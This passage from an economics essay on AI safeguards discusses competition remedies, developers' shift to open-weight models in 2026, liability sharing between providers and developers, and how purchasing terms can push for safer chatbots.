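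Developers can also complain to a competition authority. Apple defined tracking in a way that exempted its own advertising, according to Kollnig and colleagues. France fined Apple €150 million in 2025 over the design of its app tracking rule. In August 2026, Germany's competition authority made Apple's promised changes binding for seven years, with an independent trustee to monitor them, as Subscription Insider's *Apple to Change App Tracking Rules After German Probe* reported. A similar arrangement might suit AI safeguards that also protect the provider's business, since it could change the unfair part of a rule without abolishing the protection.

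### Why developers moved to open-weight models in 2026

Some developers said they moved to open-weight models in 2026 because they feared losing access to proprietary ones. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models*, which summarises an Agence France-Presse report, quotes the founders of two startups. Oren Michels of Barndoor AI said that a business built on a single proprietary model becomes much less reliable if someone can suddenly cut off its access. Haitham Mengad of the music company Stems Labs wanted to keep a powerful model rather than escape its filters. He called Fable 5 transformative for his company and said its withdrawal convinced him to take open models more seriously.

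The withdrawal can't explain the whole shift. On OpenRouter, the combined share of tokens going to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% by June. Chinese models had already overtaken American ones there by late April, weeks before Anthropic released and then withdrew Fable 5. PYMNTS reports that the rising cost of closed models was already pushing developers towards open ones. On Databricks' platform the growth came later, between July and November. It could reflect the events of June, the arrival of better cheap models, or both, since one such model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, was released at about the time of the withdrawal.

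Some companies also wanted control of their data. Several developers told AFP that they worried less about Chinese models once they could run them on their own machines.

None of the developers PYMNTS quotes said they had moved to avoid safeguards. This is only weak evidence that none of them did, because few people would tell a reporter that they wanted a model that refuses less. The security company whose customers type their own instructions could give a legitimate reason for wanting one, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would approve its product through their ordinary cybersecurity programmes. A company that sells scam messages would have a strong incentive to hide its motive and cite cost instead.

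Researchers could learn more from what developers do, because each motive should produce a different pattern.

| Motive | Who should move first | What they should do with their old model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Products with many simple requests | Keep it for difficult work |
| Reliability | Firms that lost access in June, especially outside the United States | Keep it as the main model, with the open one as a backup |
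| Control of data | Law firms, banks and hospitals | Keep it for work that isn't confidential |
| Fewer restrictions | Products whose requests the filters often block | Keep it for requests that it doesn't block |

The timing of developers' departures from a provider would also help explain them, since developers who leave after a price rise probably have different reasons from those who leave after a filter update. What they install afterwards would help too, because a hospital that moves for privacy has good reason to add its own filters, unlike a company that moved to escape filters.

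A developer's motive for leaving its provider doesn't determine how safe its product is afterwards. It loses the provider's filters whether it left to save money or to be rid of them. In Tsoy's model, a developer with a safety target of 100 that had received 60 from its provider would now supply all 100 itself. One that had received 120 would also supply only 100, so its product would become less safe. The lamp-shop firm probably resembles the second developer, and it might not realise how much safety its provider had been supplying.

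Developers may not be able to keep using open-weight models to avoid government restrictions. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told AFP that if models as capable as Mythos are a security risk, China won't want them to be open.

### Lawsuits and purchasing terms

Courts and customers can make a developer care about harm whose cost would otherwise fall on other people. The lamp-shop firm had no financial reason to keep its safeguard when it expected to pay for a tenth of the damage from fires. If a court ruling raised its share to half, it would expect to pay $25,000 a year without the safeguard and would spend $12,000 to keep it. It would also have a reason to ask its provider for a model that handles electrical questions better.

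Moving liability from developers to the provider may do little for safety, because the provider can raise its fees to match. If a court makes the provider pay $40 of every $100 in accident costs, it can charge developers $40 more. Tsoy finds that dividing existing liability this way leaves safety investment unchanged. New liability increases investment if companies can prevent most of the accidents, but can reduce it if they can't, because the added liability makes the whole business less profitable.

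This result assumes that everyone can pay what they owe. If one serious fire would bankrupt the lamp-shop firm, it couldn't pay its full share of the liability, and shifting more of that share to a wealthy provider would increase what the two companies together expect to pay. The provider would then have a reason to check what the firm does. It might also stop serving small firms, or require them to carry insurance that they can't buy.

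Purchasing terms work faster than lawsuits because the developer needs the contract now. Suppose a chain with 300 shops pays the firm $50 a month for each and won't renew without proof that the assistant refers questions about electrical faults to a human. The chain is worth $180,000 a year, so the firm will readily spend $20,000 on tests. The firm's other 700 shops get the same assistant and benefit without asking. A large buyer can therefore solve the free-rider problem that stops small firms from pressing for safeguards.

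Buyers ask only for the safeguards that matter to them. A chain of lamp shops will ask whether its chatbot's advice could cause a fire, but probably not whether someone could use the chatbot to write malware. Protections against harm to strangers are the hardest to get into a purchasing contract because strangers have no part in the purchase.

No study seems to have examined yet whether lawsuits or purchasing terms make AI developers demand more from their providers. Evidence from apps suggests that law helps, though perhaps not by much. Kesler and colleagues found that apps were about four percentage points more likely to comply when serving users in Europe, where privacy law is stricter. Kollnig and colleagues found it worrying that a few changes by Apple seemed to have done more for privacy in apps than years of work by regulators. The law already required consent to tracking, but Apple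 could switch off the identifier used for it.
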